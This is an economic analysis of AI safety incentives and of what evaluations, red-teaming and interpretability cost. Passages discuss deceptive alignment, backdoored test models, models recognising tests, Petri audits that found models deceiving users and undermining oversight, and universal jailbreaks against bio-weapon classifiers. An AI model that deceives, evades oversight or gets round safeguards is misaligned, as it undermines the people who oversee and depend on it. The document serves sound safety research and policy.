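The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel proposes several rewards for AI safety and argues in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that they are more realistic than mandates in the United States, where there is little political support for restricting AI companies. Whether each reward would work depends largely on whether the government can specify in advance what it is paying for.

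One proposal is a tax credit for safety research. It follows the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on diseases too rare to interest drug companies. The biggest AI developers have plenty of money, but Arbel thinks a credit could still influence how they use their next team of engineers or cluster of chips. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by Arbel's account gave the team only 1% to 2%.

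To grant this credit, the tax authority would have to define safety research, but not successful research. Officials can identify a rare disease by counting patients, but the boundary between safety and capability research is much less clear. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could present ordinary progress as safety work. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to such subsidies. The reply is that developers already have strong incentives to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense and could damage their reputations. Arbel and the tax expert Mirit Eyal have also designed audits to prevent abuse.

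That reply is convincing about diversion but less so about relabelling. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research and reclassifies $50 million of work it would have done anyway as safety research. A 20% credit would pay it $10 million. The government would get no extra safety research for its money, although capabilities would advance no faster. Paying only for increases over past spending would reduce the waste. An ordinary tax credit would also be worth nothing to a non-profit testing group that pays no tax.

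Arbel would also give customers a credit, perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI systems that have passed a safety certification. Since the credit would apply to foreign systems too, it could influence developers that American law does not reach. The proposal depends on defining success. Arbel would certify properties including robustness to attacks and resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. Testers can count how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds, but they have no agreed way to establish that a model is not deceiving them. Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet and suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. But a firm planning a three-year research project would not know what standard its invention would have to meet.

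The reward would also be far larger than the cost of testing. If a developer had $10 billion a year in eligible sales, certification would give its customers $1 billion in tax credits, whether the test was thorough or trivial. The developer would have a strong incentive to lobby for an easy test and to train its models to pass it. Of Arbel's proposals, this one seems the most likely to produce certificates that take little safety work to earn.

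A third kind of reward would give priority in federal procurement, along with benefits such as faster security clearances, to firms that demonstrate leadership in safety. "Leadership" is too vague for a contract. An agency could specify its own needs more precisely, for instance by asking for evidence that an AI agent handling benefit claims does not leak personal data. But it would have less reason to ask about dangers to people outside the agency.

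Arbel's patent proposal deals directly with copying. An inventor would have to license a patented safety method to anyone who wanted it, for a modest royalty. Officials would not need to predict which methods will work, because rivals would pay only for those they found useful. In the earlier example, a royalty of a quarter of each rival's savings was enough to make the tool profitable. However, royalties may be hard to collect, because a developer can run an interpretability tool on its own unreleased models without anyone outside knowing. Rivals also would not pay for a method that protected only the public.

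Arbel would also award a presidential medal to about three organisations a year if they publish some of their safety practices or tools. Judges can recognise good work when they see it, so they would not need to define it exactly beforehand. In the same article, Arbel proposes a public leaderboard for safety and argues that firms cannot reliably fake prestige. That may be true of the medal, but developers already game benchmarks and could game a leaderboard too.

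### A purchase commitment for safety tools

A purchase commitment would need a much more exact definition of what qualifies than a medal would. The idea has come up in AI safety, though not in much detail. In a comment on Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a short introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader mentions a group that was considering an AMC for AI safety credits but doesn't say what a credit would represent.

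A buyer could train several models with hidden flaws, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears, and promise to buy the first interpretability tool that found at least eight in ten of them with few false alarms. Because the buyer planted the flaws, it could score every tool exactly. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so a tool could meet the target and still miss the flaws that matter. The buyer could reduce this risk by withholding part of the payment until the tool had found serious problems in models already in use.

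The vaccine programme had some protection against this sort of failure because the countries receiving the vaccine had to pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues point out that when a product is entirely new, such payments stop donors from wasting money on something that meets the specification but that nobody wants. Payments from AI developers would be a less reliable sign that a safety tool is useful, because a developer might prefer one that finds very few problems.

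Kremer and colleagues also expect firms to lobby over the specification, especially those with a product close to market. Companies that already sell AI evaluations would presumably push for a standard that their existing tests could meet. As one remedy, Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the funding.

### Paying for research or paying for results

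Suppose the interpretability tool in the earlier example had only a one-in-three chance of working. The inventor's own expected gain would then be about $6.7 million, so the government would need to offer a $23.3 million grant to make the $30 million project worthwhile. A prize would have to be $70 million, because the inventor would have only a one-in-three chance of winning it. On average, the prize would also cost the government $23.3 million.

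In practice, the choice between a grant and a prize depends on who can best judge a project's chances and who can afford to lose the money. A government that gives grants pays even if the work fails, and it has to pick the projects, although the researchers usually know more about their chances. A prize attracts people who are willing to bet on their own idea, but they need $30 million up front and will probably lose it. A large developer could survive that loss, but a university group could not. If investors wanted compensation for the risk, the prize would have to be more than $70 million.

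Most of the evidence suggests that paying for results works better once a technology is fairly mature. In Finkelstein's study, higher demand led to more clinical trials but had no detectable effect on earlier research. The pneumococcal commitment mainly expanded the supply of vaccines that firms had nearly finished. Baum and colleagues found that research subsidies were associated with more solar patents, while feed-in tariffs were not. Kremer and colleagues think commitments for more distant inventions might do more good overall, but they see such commitments as an addition to research funding. They also expect politicians to prefer targets that firms can reach before the next election.

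In AI safety, paying for results makes most sense where testers already know how to score them, as with evaluations of whether a model can carry out known kinds of cyberattack. Much of interpretability is not at that stage, so grants are probably the better choice there. Some grants could fund building models with planted flaws and testing how closely those flaws resemble natural ones. A government would need to know this before promising $70 million for a tool to find flaws.

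## What evaluations cost and which parts can get cheaper

Evaluations are further along than interpretability, and some testers have published what they spend on them. Most of the figures are for tests of general ability, such as coding or web research, but tests for dangerous abilities involve the same steps. If testers use one test on N models, the cost per model is roughly

cost per model = (D + H)/N + T·k·(n·p + g) + R

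D is the cost of designing the tasks, and H is the cost of having people attempt them for comparison. T is the number of tasks, k is the number of times the model attempts each task, n is the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in an attempt, and p is the price of a token. g is the cost of grading an attempt, and R is the cost of reading the results to find out why the model passed or failed.

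| Part of the cost | Does repetition lower it? | Does testing more models lower it? | Does cheaper computing lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Somewhat, as designers gain skill | Yes, per model | A little |
| Human comparison runs | Hardly | Yes, per model | No |
| Model runs | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |
| Grading | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes, if a model does the grading |
| Reading the results | Yes | Somewhat | Partly |

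These are rough judgements. They matter because a mandate can increase the number of tests and models tested, but has little influence on the price of computing.

### People's time

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, often spends person-months on a single set of tests, according to Steinhardt. Much of that time goes to timing people on the same tasks, because METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its original suite drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would cost about $250,000.

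Practice does little to reduce this cost. A task that takes an expert a week will still take a week however many tests the organiser has run, and tasks have to get longer as models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number taking at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The extra tasks made the test more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

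Designers also have to check that a task measures what it is supposed to. In the original version of an airline customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Designers probably get better at spotting such mistakes, and AI models may be able to do some of the writing and checking.

### The cost of running a model

The fullest public accounts of model runs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on the same tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run.

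Costs vary widely around that average. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article linked to the EvalEval Coalition's project for sharing evaluation data, reports that a single pass through GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, can cost $2,829 before discounts for text the model has already processed. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports a median cost of $140 for GAIA and roughly $800 for running one agent on all the HAL benchmarks in the study. Since $800 is small compared with the cost of months of skilled labour, computing may not be the main expense of evaluating a typical agent.

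Part of the range comes from the price of the model. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents. Much of the rest comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls when it retries. The EvalEval article cites a $22,000 comparison by the Exgentic project, which found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

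Spending more on an evaluation often doesn't produce a better result. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Testers could learn from experience to avoid such waste, which would be a case of learning-by-doing. But they would have to relearn some of what they knew for each new model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

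Reliable results cost more because agents often fail a task they have passed before. The EvalEval article cites an agent that solved 60% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% consistently over eight. Running every HAL test eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, but would reduce the random error from run-to-run variation by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each test once because they could not afford more, and they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

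Grading can be expensive too when the answer is a long piece of work. PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria. The EvalEval article estimates $8,000 for the agent's runs and $1,320, or $66 a paper, for a cheap AI model to grade them. A stronger grader would cost about $830 a paper, twice what the agent's runs cost per paper. A simplified version of the test grades the code without running it. This lowers the cost of grading to $10 a paper and halves the cost of the runs, but the test no longer checks whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

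### Cheap runs understate ability

An evaluator can also save money by stopping the model sooner. Tests normally limit the tokens a model may use on each task, and a model that reaches the limit fails the task. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports how this limit affects results on cyberattack tasks. The best recent models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours when the limit was 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when it was 50 million.

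AISI has a set of 71 such tasks. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, running each task five times would cost about $890 per model under the lower limit and about $17,750 under the higher one, if every attempt used all its tokens. The actual cost would be lower because an attempt ends when the model succeeds.

The cost rises further as tasks get longer. AISI finds that a task a person could do in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with a limit below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be advancing, since the trend in cyber ability over the past year was about 60% steeper when AISI measured it with the larger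 limit.

More tokens do not always raise scores much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), the technical paper behind some of this work, tested six models with far more tokens than testers usually allow. Increasing the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points, although the gain varied widely between models. On a medical benchmark, increasing it from 16,000 tokens to 10 million raised scores by only 0.3 points. Testers cannot easily tell beforehand how much difference more tokens will make on a given test. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that still gives informative results, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. If it succeeds, this research will lower the cost of testing far more than practice could.

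The easiest way to cut the cost of a test also makes a model look less dangerous, which is a problem for a mandate. If a rule required "an evaluation for cyberattack ability" without specifying a budget, a developer could use the smaller limit, pay a twentieth as much and report a less alarming result. Compliance would become cheaper, but running the same test would cost as much as before. A regulator could prevent this by requiring scores at several budgets, including a large one. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues already recommend reporting scores this way.

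### Testing with fewer tasks

Researchers have greatly shrunk static tests, in which a model only answers questions. HELM, a broad set of tests released in 2022, cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. Later work found that 0.5% to 1% of the computing would have ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another project cut a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%, because many of the questions were redundant.

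Agent tests can be trimmed much less, because they often contain only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each task needs a long run whose outcome depends partly on luck. The EvalEval article puts the possible reduction at 2 to 3.5 times.

That estimate comes from Ndzomga, who proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have passed. The information a task provides about an agent's ability is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of agents that pass it. This is greatest when q is one half, and zero when every agent passes or every agent fails. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, strictly a 1.8- to 3.3-fold reduction, and the remaining tasks still ranked agents in much the same order.

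However, the shorter tests were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark, especially when the agent was unlike those Ndzomga had used to choose the tasks. Ndzomga warns against using the method to measure an agent's absolute ability. That rules it out for many safety tests, which measure whether a model can do something dangerous, not whether it is better than its rivals. The method also starts by removing the tasks that almost no agent has passed, which are the tasks that would reveal a new threat in a test of dangerous abilities.

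Testers also face a start-up cost, because they have to run about five to ten agents on the full benchmark before they can choose tasks reliably, and closer to 15 for stable results. They may have to choose again after a large jump in ability. That is a reasonable investment for a public leaderboard with a hundred entries, but less reasonable for a test that a few frontier developers take once or twice a year.

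Some tests hardly shrink because the agent has to train models as part of the task. MLE-Bench, for example, gives an agent 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, and one run through all of them costs about $5,500. Tests like this measure how well AI can do AI research, which safety researchers watch closely because it could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

### Computing gets cheaper without a mandate

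Despite all these expenses, AI itself is getting much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. The cost of a 1,000-question test would have fallen from $300 to 40 cents.

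The cost of matching a score falls 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a token at a given level of performance falls 10- to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold in the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics benchmarks.

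A fall this fast would make almost any series of testing costs look like a learning curve. The slope that an analyst fits to past data is b + h/g, as Nordhaus's algebra showed, where b is the effect of experience, h is the rate of outside progress and g is the growth rate of cumulative output. A 13-fold yearly fall gives h = ln 13, or 2.56. If the cumulative number of tests tripled every year, g would be ln 3, or 1.10. Even if experience had no effect at all, the fitted slope would be 2.33, and the apparent learning rate would be

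1 − 2^(−2.33) ≈ 80%

The cumulative number of tests would double every 7.6 months, and in that time the price of computing alone would fall by 80%. The table shows how the result changes with the growth of testing. The result changes little even if testers learn as fast as solar manufacturers did.

| Yearly growth in cumulative tests | Apparent learning rate with no true learning | Apparent learning rate with true learning of 20% |
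|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 92% | 94% |
| 3-fold | 80% | 84% |
| 10-fold | 54% | 63% |

When testing grows more slowly, the apparent learning rate is higher, because each doubling of cumulative testing takes longer and prices have more time to fall. A government could therefore pass a mandate that barely increased testing, see costs fall sharply, and wrongly credit the mandate.

These calculations assume that the whole cost of a test falls with the price of AI, but human labour gets no cheaper. Epoch's figure also doesn't apply directly to running the newest models. It tracks the cheapest way to match an old score, which usually means switching to a newer, smaller model. Someone who has to test a new frontier model can't switch to a cheaper one.

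Recent evaluation costs suggest that running agents on difficult tasks still costs dollars rather than cents. *Video2World* (October 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran nine agents, some using current frontier models, on 222 tasks for about $9,700, or $4.85 per attempt. HAL's average a year earlier was $1.84. The tasks are too different to show that costs are rising, but a 13-fold fall would have brought HAL's average to 14 cents.

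The fall applies more directly to supporting work that an older or smaller model can do, such as grading answers or playing a customer. In some tests, this work is a tiny share of the cost. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to test customer-service agents and reports that the extra cost of its supporting software, including the simulated customers, is well below 1% of the total. The output of the agent being tested accounts for nearly all of the rest.

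As tokens get cheaper, a thorough test also needs more of them. A tester who wants to know what a criminal could do with $1,000 of computing has to allow the model $1,000 worth of tokens. If the price falls 13-fold, the criminal can buy 13 times as many, so the tester has to raise the limit to match, and the test costs the same as before. If token prices fell as fast as Epoch's figure, the decline would offset the 20-fold increase in AISI's limit in about 14 months. After that, testers might need another increase.

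### Tests wear out

Evaluators often have to replace a test just as they are getting good at running it, because models get too strong for it, the answers leak, or models recognise it.

Evaluations can saturate very quickly. METR published its expanded suite in January 2026, but the new version was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR needed still longer tasks. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that pays for new benchmarks, gives similar examples. Leading models scored less than 2% on the mathematics test FrontierMath when it first appeared, and OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. On the PhD-level science test, o3 scored 88%, compared with a previous best of 56% and 70% for human experts. Coefficient Giving therefore asks for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Human comparison runs cost the most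 for such tasks.

A test's answers can leak to a model during training or while it is taking the test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents came across the correct answer online. They also had to throw away results from runs that had cost about $1,000, because the official agent software for τ-bench included test questions among its worked examples.

Test designers can reduce leaks by keeping some tasks private, as Coefficient Giving requires, but private tests are harder to share. If each auditor writes its own secret tasks, each has to pay for design and human comparison runs and can spread that cost over only a few models. A trusted body could hold one private set for all auditors, but a leak would then spoil the test for all of them.

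Models can also recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. One of the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' study found its test online and identified it as a dataset for benchmarking AI agents. Recognition matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, and it is why Apollo Research could not draw reliable conclusions about Claude 4.6. More realistic tests may help for a while, but they take more work to design, and the next model may be better at recognising them.

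The cost of testing each model depends heavily on how many models a test can be used for. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a test costs $400,000 to design, including the human comparison runs. For each model, the runs cost $20,000, grading costs $2,000 and reading the results costs $18,000. If the test lasts for ten models, the total is $80,000 per model. Making the runs and grading ten times cheaper would reduce it to about $60,000. But if the test lasted for only five models, the total would be about $100,000 even with the cheaper runs and grading. At the original prices, a test that lasted for 40 models would cost $50,000 per model.

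Greater demand lowers costs here only if testers can use the same test on more models before it has to be replaced. A mandate could make that possible by covering many developers at once, but if it covered the same few every year, most of the spending would go to replacement tests.

### Shared software and shared results

Software for running tests can be reused from one benchmark to the next. Setting up a benchmark used to take a person up to a week. Kapoor and colleagues reduced that to hours by writing common software that connects any agent to any of their nine benchmarks. The software also runs hundreds of tasks at once on separate machines, so a test that once took weeks finishes in hours. Running tasks in parallel saves very little money, because the model still uses the same number of tokens.

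AISI gives away a similar program called Inspect, which McFadyen and colleagues used for their main experiments and Coefficient Giving encourages its applicants to use. Free software spreads the fixed cost of development across all its users, and this economy of scale does not require a mandate. Someone still has to pay for the engineering, but a grant might do that more cheaply than a rule that made thousands of firms buy audits. The saving is limited, however, because set-up already takes only hours.

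Keeping the software working takes continual work because AI companies change their products without warning. When OpenAI released two new models, it removed a setting that many agents relied on, and those agents stopped working until developers rewrote them. Another company replaced the model behind an existing name on the day a new version came out, so tests from before and after could not be compared. A bug in a tool for recording costs took months to fix. Experience with last year's models only partly helps with this year's, as Benkard found with aircraft makers.

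Testers could also save money by sharing results. The EvalEval article says that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because the others published only a final score. The coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for detailed results and tools that convert the output of existing software, including Inspect. According to the article, using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking tests combined. That seems too strong. Using a result twice halves the cost per use, and shrinking an agent test can save at least as much when only the ranking of models matters. But sharing also works when absolute scores matter, and it does not weaken the test.

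Sharing test results reduces the number of tests needed. On a simple learning curve, running fewer tests would slow the fall in the cost of each one, but society would get the same information for less money. A mandate would encourage sharing if it required developers to publish detailed results, and discourage it if it measured compliance by the number of audits. Even with sharing, regulators would want some tests repeated independently to catch errors and cheating.

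### Docent and Wright's law

Steinhardt claims that Docent's costs already follow Wright's law, which is the most direct evidence so far for a learning curve in AI evaluation. Docent searches the records of agents' runs for behaviour that a user describes, such as guessing an answer or using the wrong credit card. Language models do the reading, which would take people a very long time. HAL's runs produced about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly a novel's worth of text per run, though much of it is repetition.

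Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on 2,184 of these records. They checked by hand samples of what it flagged and agreed with it between 87% and 100% of the time, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how often it missed something, which would have required people to read the records it did not flag. Docent improved their evaluation by helping them find the leak in τ-bench, but they do not say how much cheaper it made the evaluation.

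Practice could make evaluations cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues began with simple questions and refined them repeatedly, often into detailed decision trees. Once one user works out how to describe a certain kind of cheating, others can reuse the description. Steinhardt says that working with many users and problems lowered costs and improved quality in this way.

But Steinhardt's essay gives neither the costs nor the volumes needed to test for Wright's law. Transluce does not appear to have published a series of these figures, and neither does anyone else for AI evaluations in general. The public figures come from different tests, models and years, so nobody can fit a curve to them. Steinhardt also has an interest in the claim, because Transluce makes Docent.

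Docent's costs would probably have fallen even if Transluce had learned nothing, because the models it uses to read records have become much cheaper. To show that experience mattered, Transluce could have successive versions of Docent look for the same known faults in the same records, and report the tokens and staff hours each version needed to find a fixed share of those faults. Counting tokens and hours instead of dollars would remove the effect of falling prices, and using the same underlying model each time would separate improvements in Docent from improvements in the models.

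## What red-teaming and interpretability cost

A tester who runs a fixed evaluation knows roughly how many tasks the model will attempt and what they will cost. But a red team may find a serious flaw in ten minutes or find nothing in weeks, so a buyer can agree on the price of the search in advance but not the price of each flaw. Interpretability is even harder to price because its methods are new and researchers keep replacing them.

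### Automated audits

A human red-teamer thinks of a situation in which a model might misbehave, acts it out in conversation, and checks the replies. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other models to do most of this work. A person writes a "seed", a short set of instructions describing a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software the scenario needs, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic's announcement, *Petri*, reports that a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. When the developers first ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 seeds, they found models deceiving users, undermining oversight and helping people with harmful plans.

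Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. The researchers ran each seed with two different auditors, which gave 362 conversations per model, and had three judges score each conversation. If a person needed an hour to hold and write up each conversation, testing one model would take nine weeks and cost about $36,000 at $100 an hour. The price of an automated run depends on the length of the conversations and on which models serve as auditor, target and judge. Users can choose all three in the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. If each conversation used half a million tokens, including judging, at an average of $3 per million, testing one model would cost about $540.

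Writing good seeds still takes skilled people. Anthropic reports that its researchers spend most of the time thinking of possible behaviours and scenarios. They then try rough drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrite whatever did not work. Because this cost is fixed, the cost per model falls as more models are tested, as long as the seeds remain usable.

Seeds become less useful when models learn to recognise them as tests. To slow this down, the researchers rewrote many seeds by hand and added a classifier that checks whether each of the auditor's moves is realistic. Together, these changes led to a median reduction of 47% in the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But the rewritten scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour among mundane details, and some models missed them. Those models took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative,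 which could be mistaken for an improvement in the models.

Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. They showed, for example, that Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models. They can't show how often a model would deceive users in ordinary use, because the scores depend on how many of the seeds invite deception. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Lawmakers could therefore require developers to run Petri, but would have trouble choosing a passing score.

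### Automated attacks and human experts

Red teams also look for ways around the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding serious flaws, and hundreds of people have taken part. It has now built an automated system to do the same job. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares the two on the company's biological weapons classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges. Eight bounty questions were each paired with three generations of classifiers, and the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

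This is strong evidence that machines can take over much of the search, at least for one well-defined kind of flaw. It is weaker evidence about cost, because Anthropic gives no price for either method. Elapsed time is a poor substitute, since bounty hunters may work only a few hours a week while an automated system may use a lot of computing at once. Anthropic also ran the comparison and judged the results itself. People had already decided which questions were worth asking, which may be harder to automate.

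Sharing such a system would be risky, because a tool that reliably gets past safeguards against biological weapons would be very useful to a criminal. Anthropic can give Petri away because knowing that a model sometimes lies to users is little help to criminals. But each developer may have to build its own system for testing safeguards, or let a trusted body such as AISI test everyone's with one system. A trusted tester would spread the cost over more models, but it would need to protect the tool from theft.

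### Why a flaw can cost more as safeguards improve

A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its team found one in every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. If an expert costs $200 an hour, a 40-fold increase from ten minutes would raise the cost of finding a jailbreak from $33 to about $1,330.

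The experts had not become worse at their job. The safeguards had improved, so the higher price was good news. The cost of finding a flaw is roughly

cost per flaw = a / s

where a is the cost of one attempt and s is the chance that it succeeds. Practice and automation lower a, while better safeguards lower s. Suppose an attempt used to cost $100 and succeed one time in five, and now costs $10 and succeeds one time in 200. Attempts have become ten times cheaper, yet the cost per flaw has risen from $500 to $2,000. An analyst who plotted the cost per flaw against the number of exercises would get a negative learning rate, as researchers did for American nuclear plants, even though the testers had improved enormously.

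A regulator could separate progress in safeguards from progress in red-teaming by holding one of them constant. To measure safeguards, it could have the same team spend the same number of hours attacking an old model and a new one. To measure red-teaming, it could ask successive teams to break into one old model that none of them had seen before. The first measurement is useful for deciding whether a model is safe enough, but only the second could reveal a learning curve in red-teaming.

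FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, measures a model's security by what it costs to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them. Dollars are a convenient unit but a less dependable one than watts, because a more skilled attacker might have spent less. The figure could also fall without any change in the model if computing became cheaper.

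Strong safeguards in one area may be poor evidence to a buyer that the rest of the model is well protected. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had invested in protecting a narrow set of subjects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI similarly attributes differences between companies mostly to how much effort and money each has put into its defences. If a mandate covered only biological weapons, developers would have good reason to improve those safeguards and little reason to improve the others.

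Rising costs also complicate paying testers for each flaw they find. A $1,000 reward would be generous while a flaw took ten minutes to find, but if testers' time costs $200 an hour, it would not cover seven hours of searching. Testers would leave just as the remaining flaws became hardest to find, unless the buyer kept raising the reward or also paid for unsuccessful searches. If the buyer paid for time instead, a team that found nothing would get the same fee whether the model was secure or the team was incompetent. The buyer could check the team's competence by also having it test a model with known flaws.

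### Methods, models and questions

The three main costs of interpretability are inventing a method and writing the software for it, adapting the method to each new model, and using it to answer particular questions, such as whether the model detected that it was being tested.

The Jacobian lens, a recent method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, involves both one-time and recurring work. Language models process text in a series of layers, and the lens uses a separate mathematical map to translate each layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards some of the noisy data used to fit those maps. Nobody has to invent the improvement again, especially since they released the code. However, new maps have to be fitted for every new model. Applying the fitted maps to a conversation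 takes little computing, but a person or an AI agent still has to interpret the output.

If F is the fixed cost of the method, n is the number of models that people use it on, and c is the cost of adapting it to one model and asking the questions, then

average cost per model = F/n + c

Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and $100,000 to use on each model. The table shows how the average cost per model changes even if nobody gets better at using the method.

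| Models (n) | Average cost per model | Fall in the average if n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.1 million | 50% |
| 10 | $1.1 million | 45% |
| 100 | $200,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | $110,000 | 5% |

Each doubling in the number of models halves the fixed cost per model, but c, the cost of each use of the method, stays at $100,000. The average cost therefore falls quickly at first, by more than twice solar's 20% per doubling, and then levels off near $100,000. On a true learning curve, c would fall too.

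If the fixed cost is the problem, a government could pay the $10 million once and publish the method, and every developer would immediately face a cost of $100,000. The case for a mandate would be stronger if practice lowered c, or if the prospect of sales led somebody to invent a method with a lower c.

Like evaluations, methods have to stay in use long enough to spread their cost over many models. If ten frontier models appear each year, a method that researchers replace after one year costs $1.1 million per model, while one they use for five years costs $300,000.

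### The cost of a feature dictionary

For several years, the leading approach to interpretability was to train a feature dictionary. A model's neurons are small units that each produce one number as the model processes text. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers trained a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to separate the neurons' activity into "features" that each stood for one concept. Anthropic first did this on a one-layer model, without knowing whether it would work on a large one. The company later trained three of these networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

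Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes the steps for a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. The company tried many training settings and datasets, trained the dictionary, had software write a label for each feature, and then developed ways to change the model's behaviour through the features. Developers describe these steps more often than they publish the bill, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train one dictionary is about

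2·P·T + 6·S·T

where P is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, S is the number in the dictionary, and T is the number of tokens of text. The first term covers running the model and the second covers training the dictionary. Llama-3-8B has 8 billion parameters. A dictionary with 65,536 features for one of its layers would have about 537 million. With a billion tokens, training would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second would finish in 13 hours, at a cost of about $40 if it rented for $3 an hour.

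That is very cheap, but Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and a team might try 20 settings for each, bringing the total to about $26,000. If the model and the dictionaries were both 100 times larger, the total would be about $2.6 million. A team that already knew from practice which settings worked could skip most of the trials. It would still need the final training run, because a dictionary made for one model does not fit the next.

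Labelling could cost far more than training. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would contain about 2.1 million features. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 175,000 hours to label them, or nearly a century of full-time work. A language model that read 5,000 tokens per feature, at $3 per million, could label them all for about $31,000. But a description based on a few examples can be wrong. If an AI agent instead ran experiments, using 200,000 tokens per feature, the labels would cost about $1.3 million. These estimates depend on my assumptions about prices and effort, but they suggest that automated labelling matters a great deal and that cheaper AI would reduce the cost of interpretability with or without a mandate.

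### Neurons may be readable after all

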